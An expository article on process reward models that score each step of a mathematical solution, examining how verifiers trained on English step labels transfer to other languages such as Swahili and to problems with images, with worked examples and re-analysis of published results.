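# Process reward models across languages and in visual reasoning

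## What a step verifier does and what transfer means

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution by how likely that step is to be correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. Both are verifiers, which are models that judge solutions, and the model that writes the solutions is the generator. Researchers first developed PRMs for mathematics (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026), and most of the step-labelled solutions used to train them are in English.

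A small geometry problem shows how the two kinds of verifier differ:

> A rectangle is 9 cm long and 5 cm wide. A square has the same perimeter. What is the area of the square?

Suppose a generator solves a problem in three steps. It calculates the perimeter of a rectangle as 2 × (9 + 5) = 28 cm, then the side of a square with the same perimeter as 28 ÷ 2 = 14 cm, and finally the area of the square as 14 × 14 = 196 cm². The second step is wrong because a square has four sides, so the side should be 28 ÷ 4 = 7 cm and the area 49 cm². A good ORM gives the whole solution one low score. A PRM scores each step, say 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, and the low second score shows where the error is.

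### Training on step labels

To train a PRM, developers need solutions in which the steps carry labels, y = 1 for a correct step and y = 0 for an incorrect one. The PRM outputs a probability r for each step, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss, summed over the K steps of the solution:

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ], with i running from 1 to K

Only the first term counts for a correct step, and only the second for an incorrect one. In the example, the loss is −log 0.95, about 0.05, for the first step and −log(1 − 0.40), about 0.51, for the second. Had the PRM scored the faulty step at 0.95, the loss for that step would have been about 3.00, so confident mistakes add the most to the total loss. An ORM's loss has the same form but is computed once for the whole solution, because the solution has a single label. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and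 colleagues, 2025) calls a PRM that outputs its score directly "discriminative". A "generative" PRM first writes a critique of the step, then uses it to score the step.

The third step of the example is hard to label. 14 × 14 is 196, so the step is correct given what came before it, but it is useless as an answer to the problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) avoided this difficulty by using labels only up to the first incorrect step. The team, at OpenAI, paid people to mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They released the result as PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They mostly showed the labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best PRM so far had rated highly, because the PRM could still learn from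 these.

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced it with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. A language model writes several continuations from each step (eight, in their training data), and the step's label depends on how many reach the known final answer. The soft version of this Monte Carlo step label is the fraction that succeed, and the hard version is 1 if any of them does. They used this method to label roughly 440,000 solutions.

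Monte Carlo labeling also mislabels steps in a predictable way. Most continuations from the wrong step "the side is 14 cm" will end at 196, but one in eight might go back, redo the division and finish at 49. The soft label is then 0.125, and the hard label marks the step as correct. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell when they sampled more, since each extra continuation is another chance of a lucky recovery. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, attribute the problem to training a PRM, which is supposed to judge whether a step is correct, on labels that estimate whether the solution can still succeed. They kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a large language model acting as judge agreed on the location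 of the error. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors much better than one trained on all the data with Monte Carlo labels alone.

### From step scores to a chosen solution

To compare whole solutions, a PRM user has to turn several step scores into one number. The usual rules are the mean, the minimum and the product. The flawed solution above has scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, so its mean is 2.25 ÷ 3 = 0.75, its minimum is 0.40 and its product is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.34. Set it against a correct solution about which the PRM is lukewarm throughout:

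| Rule | Flawed solution (0.95, 0.40, 0.90) | Correct solution (0.72, 0.72, 0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Of the three rules, only the mean selects the wrong solution here. In practice the choice often matters less. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and they note that the product slightly penalises longer solutions. Math-Shepherd used the minimum, and some recent work still does, such as *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026). Two other papers use the mean. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests English-trained verifiers on solutions in other languages, and *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier on visual solutions.

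A fourth option is to use only the last step's score. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked clearly better than the minimum or the product for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for PRMs trained on human labels or labels from a judge model. This makes sense if a Monte Carlo score is a forecast of success, since the last forecast is based on the most information.

The simplest use of the resulting number is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. The baseline to beat is majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. The upper limit is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, because the verifier can only choose among those solutions. With eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Zhang and colleagues measured a baseline of 66.2% and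 an upper limit of 74.7%, averaged over seven benchmarks. Their own PRM of the same size reached 67.6%. Gains of a point or two are ordinary in this field and should be judged against the limited room for improvement.

Guided search uses the verifier earlier, to choose among candidate next steps while the generator is still writing the solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, beam search. With a budget of 16, the generator samples 16 first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best four. The generator then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end.

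Guided search depends much more on the verifier than best-of-N does. In the experiments of Snell and colleagues, it clearly beat best-of-N at small compute budgets but often did worse at large ones, where it found solutions padded with repetitive steps that the PRM scored highly. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse why. A score that is wrongly low makes the search permanently discard a good partial solution, and one that is wrongly high makes it use compute on a dead end. A search that always takes the highest of many noisy scores also tends to select partial solutions that were overrated by chance. They also cite evidence that the problem worsens when solutions differ from the verifier's training data, as they do when an English-trained verifier scores solutions in another language.

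### Checking the verifier itself

Best-of-N evaluation measures a verifier indirectly, by the final answers it helps select. Step-level evaluation compares the verifier's judgment of each step with a human's, usually after applying a threshold such as 0.5 to convert the verifier's scores into judgments.

The best-known test of this kind is *ProcessBench* (2024), for which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts mark the earliest error, if any, in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, a verifier must identify that step or report that it found no error. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. A verifier that approves every solution gets 0% on the solutions with errors and therefore scores 0 overall.

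Macro F1 measures how well a verifier classifies individual steps as correct or incorrect. It is the average of the F1 on correct steps and the F1 on incorrect steps, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For each class, precision is the share of steps the verifier put there that belong there, and recall is the share of steps that belong there that the verifier found. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of step errors in problems with images, uses the same average under the name RM-Score.

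A verifier that labels every step as correct gets a macro F1 of 33.3 out of 100 on a test set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect steps. On correct steps, its recall is 1 and its precision is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5, so its F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.667. It identifies none of the incorrect steps, so its F1 on those is 0. The average of the two is 0.333. Flipping a coin for each step would score about 50. If the test set had two correct steps for every incorrect one, the same verifier would score 40.0, so macro F1 scores from test sets with different mixes of labels are hard to compare. They cannot be compared with ProcessBench scores at all, even though both are called F1.

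Best-of-N and step-level evaluation can rank the same verifiers in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels and another on 264,000 with human labels. The Monte Carlo PRM was slightly ahead in best-of-eight, 65.9% to 64.9%, but far behind on ProcessBench, 40.1 to 56.5. This is partly because solutions with correct answers often contain bad reasoning. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, experts found an error in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest set. Accepting such solutions raises a verifier's best-of-N score but lowers its step-level score.

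### One problem in three versions

Here is the rectangle problem in Swahili:

> Mstatili una urefu wa sm 9 na upana wa sm 5. Mraba una mzingo sawa na wa mstatili huo. Eneo la mraba ni kiasi gani?

The numbers and equations are the same as before. A PRM trained only on English steps could check that 2 × (9 + 5) is 28 from the arithmetic alone. To catch the mistaken division by 2, it has to interpret *mraba* as "square" and recognize that the step is about one of the square's sides.

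In the third version the text is English again, but part of the information has moved:

> The figure shows a rectangle 5 cm wide. A square has the same perimeter. What is the area of the square?

The length of 9 cm now appears only as a label in the drawing, and the generator is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Suppose it misreads the label as 6. It writes that the perimeter is 2 × (6 + 5) = 22 cm, the side 5.5 cm and the area 30.25 cm². The arithmetic is valid, but the answer is wrong because of a perception error, a step that misstates what the image shows. Dividing the perimeter by 2 was a reasoning error, a step that draws a wrong conclusion from its premises. A verifier that receives only text can catch reasoning errors, but it can't check for perception errors because it doesn't see the image.

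There are three ways to get a verifier for the Swahili version. Zero-shot transfer uses a verifier trained without Swahili step labels. The term refers only to the step labels, since the underlying language model's general training may well have included plenty of Swahili. Training on the target uses only Swahili step labels. Mixed training combines Swahili step labels with labels in English and perhaps other languages. Languages in the step-labelled data are called seen languages, and the rest are called unseen. The same three options exist for problems with images and for subjects such as chemistry or law.

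Transfer is harder to measure than to define. A lower best-of-N score in Swahili may only mean that the generator writes worse Swahili solutions, which lowers the ceiling for any verifier. The result can also depend on the metric. If a PRM scored every Swahili solution somewhat lower but kept them in the same order, best-of-N would not change, but many correct steps could fall below the threshold and lower macro F1. Even a change of generator can make a verifier less effective. Snell and colleagues found that a PRM trained on PRM800K was largely ineffective on solutions by Google's PaLM 2, in the same language and on the same kind of problem. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were too different from PaLM 2's.

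An early result in chemistry and physics was more encouraging. Lightman and colleagues had their mathematics PRM choose among 100 solutions to each question from recent American school exams. In chemistry, it got 80.0% of questions right, compared with 68.9% for their ORM and 71.7% for majority voting. In physics, the figures were 86.7%, 77.8% and 82.2%. There were only 60 chemistry and 45 physics questions, so the PRM's lead over voting in physics was two questions. Both subjects are also about as close to mathematics as other subjects get, since the questions were in English and involved a lot of calculation.

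That leaves three questions. Does a verifier trained on English mathematics still work when the solution is in another language? Does it work when the problem depends on an image? And are those two gaps similar enough to the one that appears when a mathematics verifier is used on other subjects that a remedy for one would probably help with the others?

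## English-trained verifiers on solutions in other languages

A PRM trained on English step labels picks correct solutions in German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese about as often as a PRM trained on labels in those languages. In Swahili it can do much worse. Most of the evidence comes from *Demystifying Multilingual Reasoning in Process Reward Modeling* by Wang and colleagues, which appeared in its final form in November 2025.

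### The design of the study

The team pooled PRM800K and Math-Shepherd and translated them from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese with NLLB, a machine translation model from Meta. Each solution has the same number of steps in every language, so the English labels can be reused for the translated steps. The verifier was always Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with a classifier on top. The team fine-tuned all the verifier's parameters for two epochs.

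The three PRMs differ in the language of their step labels. PRM-mono is trained on one language and scores solutions only in that language. PRM-cross is trained on English and scores solutions in every language, which is zero-shot transfer. PRM-multi is trained on all seven languages, and its averages over all the test languages are 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than those of PRM-cross.

Three generators wrote the solutions: MetaMath-Mistral-7B ("Mistral"), Llama-3.1-8B-math ("Llama") and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct ("DeepSeek"). For each problem, the verifier picked the solution with the highest mean step score out of 64. The problems came from MATH500, which has 500 competition problems that the team translated with Google Translate, and MGSM, which has 250 grade-school word problems in each language. Both tests cover 11 languages, the seven above plus Bengali, Japanese, Telugu and Thai. Wang and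 colleagues call those four unseen because PRM-multi had no step labels in them, but for PRM-cross every language except English is unseen.

### Competition problems

On MATH500, the language of the step labels made almost no difference to accuracy. Each cell gives the percent accuracy with the English-trained verifier (PRM-cross), then with the verifier trained in the test language (PRM-mono).

| Test language | Mistral | Llama | DeepSeek |
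|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.0 / 49.0 | 49.0 / 49.0 | 62.4 / 63.0 |
| German | 45.4 / 44.4 | 48.8 / 46.2 | 60.0 / 59.0 |
| Spanish | 45.0 / 45.8 | 46.6 / 45.8 | 59.8 / 60.4 |
| French | 46.8 / 45.6 | 44.8 / 44.2 | 61.4 / 59.0 |
| Russian | 46.4 / 46.0 | 44.8 / 45.8 | 57.4 / 60.2 |
| Swahili | 25.2 / 25.0 | 26.0 / 26.2 | 29.4 / 29.2 |
| Chinese | 43.8 / 41.8 | 45.2 / 46.2 | 54.0 / 55.0 |
| Average | 43.1 / 42.5 | 43.6 / 43.3 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

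The two setups are identical in English, so the English row is a useful check. With DeepSeek, their scores still differ by 0.6 points, or three problems. Either the team ran that condition twice or one of the figures is a misprint, but the averages in the bottom row differ by no more than 0.6 points.

The table has 18 comparisons in languages other than English. The English-trained verifier scores higher in 11 of them and lower in 7, with a mean lead of 0.3 points. An accuracy of 45% measured on 500 problems has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 500) = 0.022, or about 2 points.

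The biggest gaps are 2.8 points for Russian with DeepSeek and 2.6 points for German with Llama, or 14 and 13 problems. If both verifiers choose from the same 64 solutions, they will agree on most problems, and any lead must come from the problems where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 50. The standard error of the lead would then be about √50, or 7 problems. A lead of 13 is a little under two standard errors, and about one in 18 comparisons should show a lead that large by chance. The English-trained verifier does lead in German and French with all three generators. That might be a real effect of bad translation, but the three results share the same problems and verifiers, so they aren't three separate confirmations.

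From these averages, Wang and colleagues rank PRM-cross above PRM-mono for Mistral and Llama, and suggest the reason is that those two generators were trained mostly on English. Leads of 0.6 and 0.3 points are too small to need an explanation. The explanation is also odd, because the verifier scores the steps, and it starts from the same Qwen model in every case.

Even so, a tie is surprising, because the German PRM-mono was trained on a huge number of labelled German steps and PRM-cross on none. The most likely explanation is that the base model could already read German before it was trained on step labels. The labels then mainly teach it to recognise mistakes, and dividing a perimeter by 2 instead of 4 is the same mistake in any language. Solutions to competition problems also consist largely of formulas, which need no translation.

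The tie doesn't show that German step labels are useless, because the experiment compares original English solutions with German ones machine-translated by NLLB. When NLLB garbles a correct step, the step keeps its "correct" label, and PRM-mono learns from the garbled version. Training on solutions that people or models wrote in German from the start might still beat training on the English ones.

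Best-of-N results may also hide differences between verifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that two PRMs can be almost equally good at picking answers even when one is far better at finding mistakes. The same could be true of a German-trained and an English-trained verifier.

Zhang and colleagues also tested English-trained PRMs on Chinese benchmarks, which avoids machine-translated test questions. They trained two PRMs from the same Qwen base model, one on PRM800K and one on Math-Shepherd. The figures below are each PRM's accuracy minus that of majority voting, in points, when the PRM ranks solutions by the product of their step scores.

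| Generator | Training data | English benchmarks | Chinese benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM800K | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | PRM800K | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Math-Shepherd | −0.7 | −0.6 |

These PRMs did no worse relative to voting on Chinese problems than on English ones. However, they had little advantage to lose, since neither beat voting on the English benchmarks either. The English and Chinese problems also differ in difficulty, and there was no Chinese-trained PRM to compare with.

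### Word problems in Swahili

One language stands out in the MGSM results below, which show the difference between the two verifiers in points. A minus sign means the English-trained verifier did worse.

| Test language | Mistral | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +5.6 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +4.0 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| French | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Russian | +0.8 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Swahili | −8.8 | −12.0 | −13.6 |
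| Chinese | +2.4 | −2.4 | +3.4 |

In Swahili, the English-trained verifier reached 27.2%, 50.4% and 18.4% accuracy with the three generators, and the Swahili-trained one reached 36.0%, 62.4% and 32.0%. With only 250 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. This still looks like a real failure of transfer, because the Swahili-trained verifier did better with all three generators and the gaps are 2 to 3.5 times the standard error of a difference, even without accounting for the two verifiers judging the same problems.

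On MGSM, PRM-mono beats PRM-cross on average over the seven seen languages, by 81.7% to 79.3% with Llama and by 80.5% to 79.0% with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues report the reverse order for MATH500. Excluding Swahili reduces the MGSM difference to under a point with either generator.

In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026) left single-language verifiers out of their comparison because, they wrote, Wang and colleagues had found them consistently worse than multilingual ones. That is roughly right on average, but they overlooked the results on Swahili word problems, where the Swahili-trained verifier came first with every generator, ahead of even PRM-multi.

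Nobody seems to have tested why the gap appears on MGSM and not on MATH500, but a plausible reason is the content of the problems. A step in a grade-school word problem is usually a sentence about prices or ages with a small sum in it, so the verifier has to interpret everyday words, such as *mraba* in the rectangle problem. Competition solutions have more notation and fewer such words. The generators may also write so few correct Swahili solutions to competition problems that a better verifier makes little difference.

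If this is right, English step labels are enough only when the base model knows the target language well. A newer base model with better Swahili might then close the verifier's gap without any Swahili step labels. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a similar pattern in generators when it used reinforcement learning to train nine base models on reasoning tasks in various languages. Much of the improvement carried over from one language to another, but transfer was weaker for lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu, where data in the target language helped more.

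### The unseen languages, and a misprint

PRM-cross also scored solutions in Bengali, Japanese, Telugu and Thai. Wang and colleagues trained no PRM-mono for these languages, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lower accuracy is due to the verifier.

The paper's averages for these languages also contain an error. With the Mistral generator on MATH500, the main results table gives an unseen-language average of 39.1 for PRM-cross and 39.4 for PRM-multi. But the PRM-cross scores for the individual languages (43.6 in Japanese, 31.4 in Bengali, 22.0 in Telugu and 34.6 in Thai) average 32.9. The same calculation for PRM-multi gives 33.3, which matches another table in the paper. The printed PRM-cross average over all 11 languages, 39.4, is also consistent with 32.9. Accuracy therefore drops by 10 points from the seen languages to the unseen ones, not by the 4 points that the misprint implies.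 The drop is 7 points with Llama and 13 with DeepSeek.

Marking errors can cause part of a drop like this. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) studied programs that accept a final answer only if it exactly matches the reference. These programs rejected correct answers at different rates in English, Japanese and Chinese because of differences in format and script. Accounting for the format of the final answer eliminated these false rejections, but the accuracy gap between the languages remained, so marking errors were not its main cause in that data. Comparisons between PRM-mono and PRM-cross within one language are safer, since the same checker marks both.

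Results across more languages are less encouraging than those on MATH500. In *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, Son, Hong and colleagues compared several ways of using extra computation, including PRMs, on competition problems in 55 languages and found that none generalised robustly.

### Whether related languages help each other

Wang and colleagues found no clear pattern of verifiers transferring better between similar languages. They tested the verifier for each of the seven training languages on MATH500 in all 11 languages, with Llama as the generator. The Russian-trained verifier scored highest in French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai, none of which is a Slavic language or uses the Cyrillic script. In French, Swahili and Chinese, it beat the verifier trained on that language.

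This isn't a good reason to collect Russian step labels. When seven verifiers are about equally good and each score has an error of 2 points, the one that comes first in a language will often do so by luck. If the order were random in each of the 11 languages, the chance that some verifier would come first in five or more would be about 9%. The true chance is higher because every language uses the same 500 problems, so a verifier that happens to do well on them in French will tend to do well on them in Thai.

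The choice of test also matters, because on MATH500 with Llama, even Swahili labels gave no advantage on Swahili solutions (26.2% against 26.0%). If training on the target language has no visible effect, training on a related language is unlikely to have one. MGSM would be a much better test of whether relatedness matters, since Swahili labels gave a 12-point gain there with the same generator.

### Preference reward models

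There is more research on the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, which learn from pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better by a person or another model. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, collected 86,000 such pairs in English and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained one reward model per language from each of two base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested them on translated versions of RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

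The English-trained models beat the target-language ones on average in all four languages, by 4.3 to 6.0 points on the Llama base and by 2.6 to 4.3 on the Qwen base. The paper reports an overall advantage of 3 to 4%. When both kinds of reward model were used to select training data for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the English-trained ones gave equal or better results in every language.

The averages conceal a lot of variation between types of task, above all in Chinese:

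| English-trained minus Chinese-trained | Llama base | Qwen base |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −14.0 | −11.1 |
| Hard chat | +4.1 | +3.1 |
| Safety | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Reasoning | +26.7 | +16.9 |

Without the reasoning tasks, the Chinese-trained model would score higher on average with either base model. In the other three languages, the English-trained models also had some of their largest leads in reasoning. That category includes a lot of code, which looks much the same whatever the surrounding language.

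Hong and colleagues explain the English advantage by what fine-tuning does to the base model's internal representations. They gave each model the same passage in five languages and recorded the final hidden state for each, a long list of numbers that encodes the text. Stacking the five gives a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ₅, and they calculated

f = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The lowest possible value of f is 0.2. When f is close to 1, the five hidden states point in nearly the same direction, and the model has lost most of the distinctions between them. Reward models trained on English stayed closest to the base model's value, while those trained on Korean moved furthest towards 1. The shift was larger on the Llama base, where target-language training also did more harm. The proposed explanation is that a multilingual base model already represents many languages well, and that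 English training disturbs this the least.

The measurements are consistent with the argument, but they don't establish the cause. All the non-English data had been machine-translated, unlike the English data. Noise from translation could both lower accuracy and distort the representations, even if the language itself had no effect. Training a reward model on English text that had been translated into Korean and back would help separate the effect of translation from the effect of language.

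An English-trained reward model can outperform target-language models and still be much less reliable in those languages than in English. Hong and colleagues ran ArmoRM-8B, an existing reward model, on the same benchmark, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% in English to 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. *M-RewardBench*, which covers 23 languages, also found a significant gap between English and the other languages.

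It would be a mistake to carry these results straight over to PRMs, because the two kinds of model learn different things. A preference reward model minimises

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where r is the score, x the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the other one, and σ here the logistic function 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between the scores counts. Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A change of language that shifted every score by the same amount would therefore do no harm, whereas it could spoil a PRM's step judgments, which depend on a fixed threshold.

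A model judging reasoning steps also has different evidence to use from one judging chatbot responses. Two chatbot responses may differ in length, tone, layout and helpfulness, and a model can often pick the better one without following every sentence. A wrong step may differ from a right one by a single word or number. However, correctness should survive translation better than preference. A reply that sounds friendly in English can sound stiff in machine-translated Chinese, but a correct calculation such as 28 ÷ 4 = 7 stays correct. This may be why English-trained reward models clearly led in Hong and colleagues' tests, while English-trained PRMs only tied. The choice of languages could also explain some of the difference, since Hong and colleagues tested no language with as few resources as Swahili.

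### The shortage of labelled steps outside English

All the results so far depend on whole responses or final answers. A direct test would give English-trained and target-trained PRMs the same non-English solutions, with a reliable label on every step, and compare their macro F1. No such comparison seems to exist. None of the step-level benchmarks in the survey by Zheng and colleagues is multilingual, though they vary in subject, error type and input type.

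Wang and colleagues studied where their verifiers first went wrong on a Russian version of PRM800K's test set. For both PRM-mono and PRM-cross, a large share of the solutions with errors had the first wrong judgment within the first five steps. This analysis doesn't show which verifier makes more mistakes.

Newer multilingual judges don't fill the gap. *MR3* presents a reward model trained on 72 languages, but it judges responses in general. Rajaee and colleagues' verifier is an ORM trained on about 88,000 solutions in eight languages, and their method uses it to choose among solutions to the same problem in different languages. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, this raised accuracy on MGSM to 92.4%, compared with an average of 81.3% when the verifier chose within one language. The result matters for transfer because choosing across languages requires scores that are comparable between languages,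 which ordinary best-of-N doesn't require. But the verifier scored whole solutions and had training data in all eight languages.

People have begun to annotate solution steps in other languages. For *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), reviewers checked the type of each step in French solutions and which earlier steps it relied on, but did not judge whether it was correct. The most promising resource is StepMathBench, a Chinese dataset introduced in *StepMathAgent* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Six annotators, all with at least a master's degree, divided 1,000 model-written solutions to 200 problems into steps and marked each step as correct, incorrect or "correct-but-meaningless". The last label is for steps like 14 × 14 = 196 in the rectangle problem. The annotators agreed 95% of the time.

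Yang and colleagues used the set to evaluate prompted language models such as GPT-4o, not trained PRMs. The evidence that step judgments transfer between languages will remain indirect until someone tests an English-trained and a Chinese-trained PRM on the set.

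## Training one verifier on several languages

Wang and colleagues trained their third verifier, PRM-multi, on step labels in all seven languages together, including Swahili. It recovers most of the accuracy that the English-trained verifier loses on Swahili word problems. In the other languages the two verifiers are similarly accurate, so PRM-multi's main practical advantage is that one model can replace seven.

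### Making step labels by translation

This method translates an English pool of about 849,000 examples, averaging six steps each, into six languages, which produces about 32 million steps. Each translated step keeps the label of its English original, so no one labels steps in languages such as Swahili by hand.

This works only if the steps still line up with their labels. If the translation program received the faulty rectangle solution as a whole, it might merge the first two steps into one Swahili sentence. There would then be two steps for three labels, and the merged step would contain both a correct perimeter and a wrong side length. Translating each step separately keeps the boundaries, but the program then lacks context. In an isolated step, "square" could mean the shape (*cuadrado* in Spanish) or a place in a town (*plaza*).

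A translation can also make a correct step wrong. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found such errors even in MGSM, which professional translators produced. In one German problem, an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon was mistranslated as costing "5 times less".

The same mistranslation could affect the training step "A watermelon costs $20 and an orange costs 5 less, so an orange costs 20 − 5 = $15." The English step is correct and has the label 1. In the German version, an orange costs a fifth of $20, or $4, so the subtraction is wrong, but the label is still 1. The loss is therefore −log 0.10 = 2.30 if the verifier correctly gives the German step a low score of 0.10, but only 0.05 if it wrongly gives 0.95. Enough steps like this would train a verifier to score the arithmetic regardless of the wording.

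The amount of noise depends heavily on the language. For *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), native speakers corrected machine translations of 500 mathematics problems. They revised fewer than 10 problems in Hindi and 14 in Ukrainian, but all 500 in Kazakh. Typical faults were damaged formula code, wrong technical terms, bad grammar, and invented or untranslated words. A wrong term could make a step false, though bad grammar alone wouldn't. *PolyMath* (2025), which *PluraMath* extends, also warns that relying entirely on language models for translation adds significant noise. Zhou and colleagues excluded 17 of the 500 problems in a Japanese translation of MATH500 because the code for a figure was missing or the translation had changed the answer.

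Filters can remove some of these errors. For *Breaking Language Barriers in Multilingual Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), ChatGPT translated 7,473 problems with worked solutions under instructions to preserve the formulas. The team discarded any case that still had errors after five attempts, and a human check found an agreement rate of 91.2%. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) rejects a translation if fewer than 80% of the numbers survive, then translates the remaining candidates back into English and keeps the one closest to the original. The number check would miss "5 times less" because the 5 survives, but the back-translation might catch it. Wang and colleagues describe no filter of either kind, so cleaner translations might improve on their results.

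### How much PRM-multi gains

The table shows the accuracy of PRM-multi minus that of the English-trained PRM-cross, in points. The MATH500 averages for unseen languages are calculated from the scores for individual languages because the published average has a misprint.

| Test | Mistral | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, seen languages | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| MATH500, unseen languages | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1.8 |
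| MGSM, seen languages | +0.4 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| MGSM, unseen languages | −0.1 | +3.7 | +1.4 |

Wang and colleagues report that, on MATH500 in the languages seen in training, the multilingual verifier scores up to 1.2 points higher than PRM-cross and up to 1.5 points higher than the single-language PRM-mono. Both figures are for Llama, the generator with the largest gains. With Mistral and DeepSeek, the gains over PRM-mono are 0.6 and 0.5 points.

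On MGSM, most of PRM-multi's advantage over PRM-cross comes from Swahili, where it leads by 6.0 points with Llama, 9.2 with Mistral and 11.6 with DeepSeek. Without Swahili, it leads by 1.7 points with Llama but trails by 0.5 with Mistral and 0.2 with DeepSeek. Averaged over all seven seen languages, PRM-multi beats PRM-mono by 1.1 points with Llama and 0.3 with Mistral, and ties it with DeepSeek, so replacing seven verifiers with one does not lower average accuracy.

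Training the verifier on six other languages as well as English doesn't clearly make it worse on English problems. PRM-multi is 1.2 to 2.0 points worse than PRM-cross on English MGSM problems with all three generators, but 1.2 to 2.0 points better on English MATH500 problems.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that PRM-multi generalises better to unseen languages. If the verifiers again disagree on one problem in ten, the standard error of a gain in one language is about 1.4 points on MATH500 and 2 on MGSM, and averaging over four languages at best halves it. The MATH500 gains of 0.4 and 0.1 points are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and only the gains of 1.8 points with DeepSeek and 3.7 with Llama on MGSM suggest a real effect. PRM-multi does better in 17 of the 24 individual comparisons and worse in 6, with an average gain of 1.2 points, so a small benefit is more likely than not.

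The largest single gain, 8.4 points in Bengali with Llama on MGSM, needs particular caution. Bengali was the only language in MGSM where Peter and colleagues often saw models write numbers in native digits, which a simple answer checker marks as wrong. If Wang and colleagues' checker had this fault, a verifier that happened to give higher scores to solutions with Arabic numerals would seem better at judging mathematics than it was.

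PRM-multi may also have had more training data. Wang and colleagues don't give the total for the main comparison, and seven translations of one dataset could mean seven times as many examples as PRM-cross had. An experiment on generators suggests how much this might matter. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 English problems, after which it averaged 54.2% on MATH500 in 11 languages. The average was 55.8% when they added another 1,000 English problems, and 57.9% when they instead added Russian translations of the first 1,000. Extra data alone could therefore account for a little under half of the improvement with Russian translations.

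### How many languages, and how much English

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues held the total amount of training data constant and divided it evenly among one to seven languages. They tested the resulting verifiers on MGSM with Llama as the generator. Average accuracy rose up to five languages and then stopped rising. They attribute this to each language's shrinking share of the data, which falls from 20% with five languages to 14% with seven. In their view, the verifier eventually has too little data to learn any one language well, and transfer to unseen languages also suffers.

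The curve is harder to interpret because each point averages the results of all the verifiers trained on that number of languages. There are 21 ways to choose five languages out of seven but only one way to choose all seven, so the last point depends on a single verifier. The chance that the training data include a given test language also rises with the number of languages. If the team used every combination, one in seven of the single-language verifiers had Swahili labels, compared with five in seven of the five-language ones. Part of the rise would then come from more verifiers having labels in the test language, even if the languages didn't help each other.

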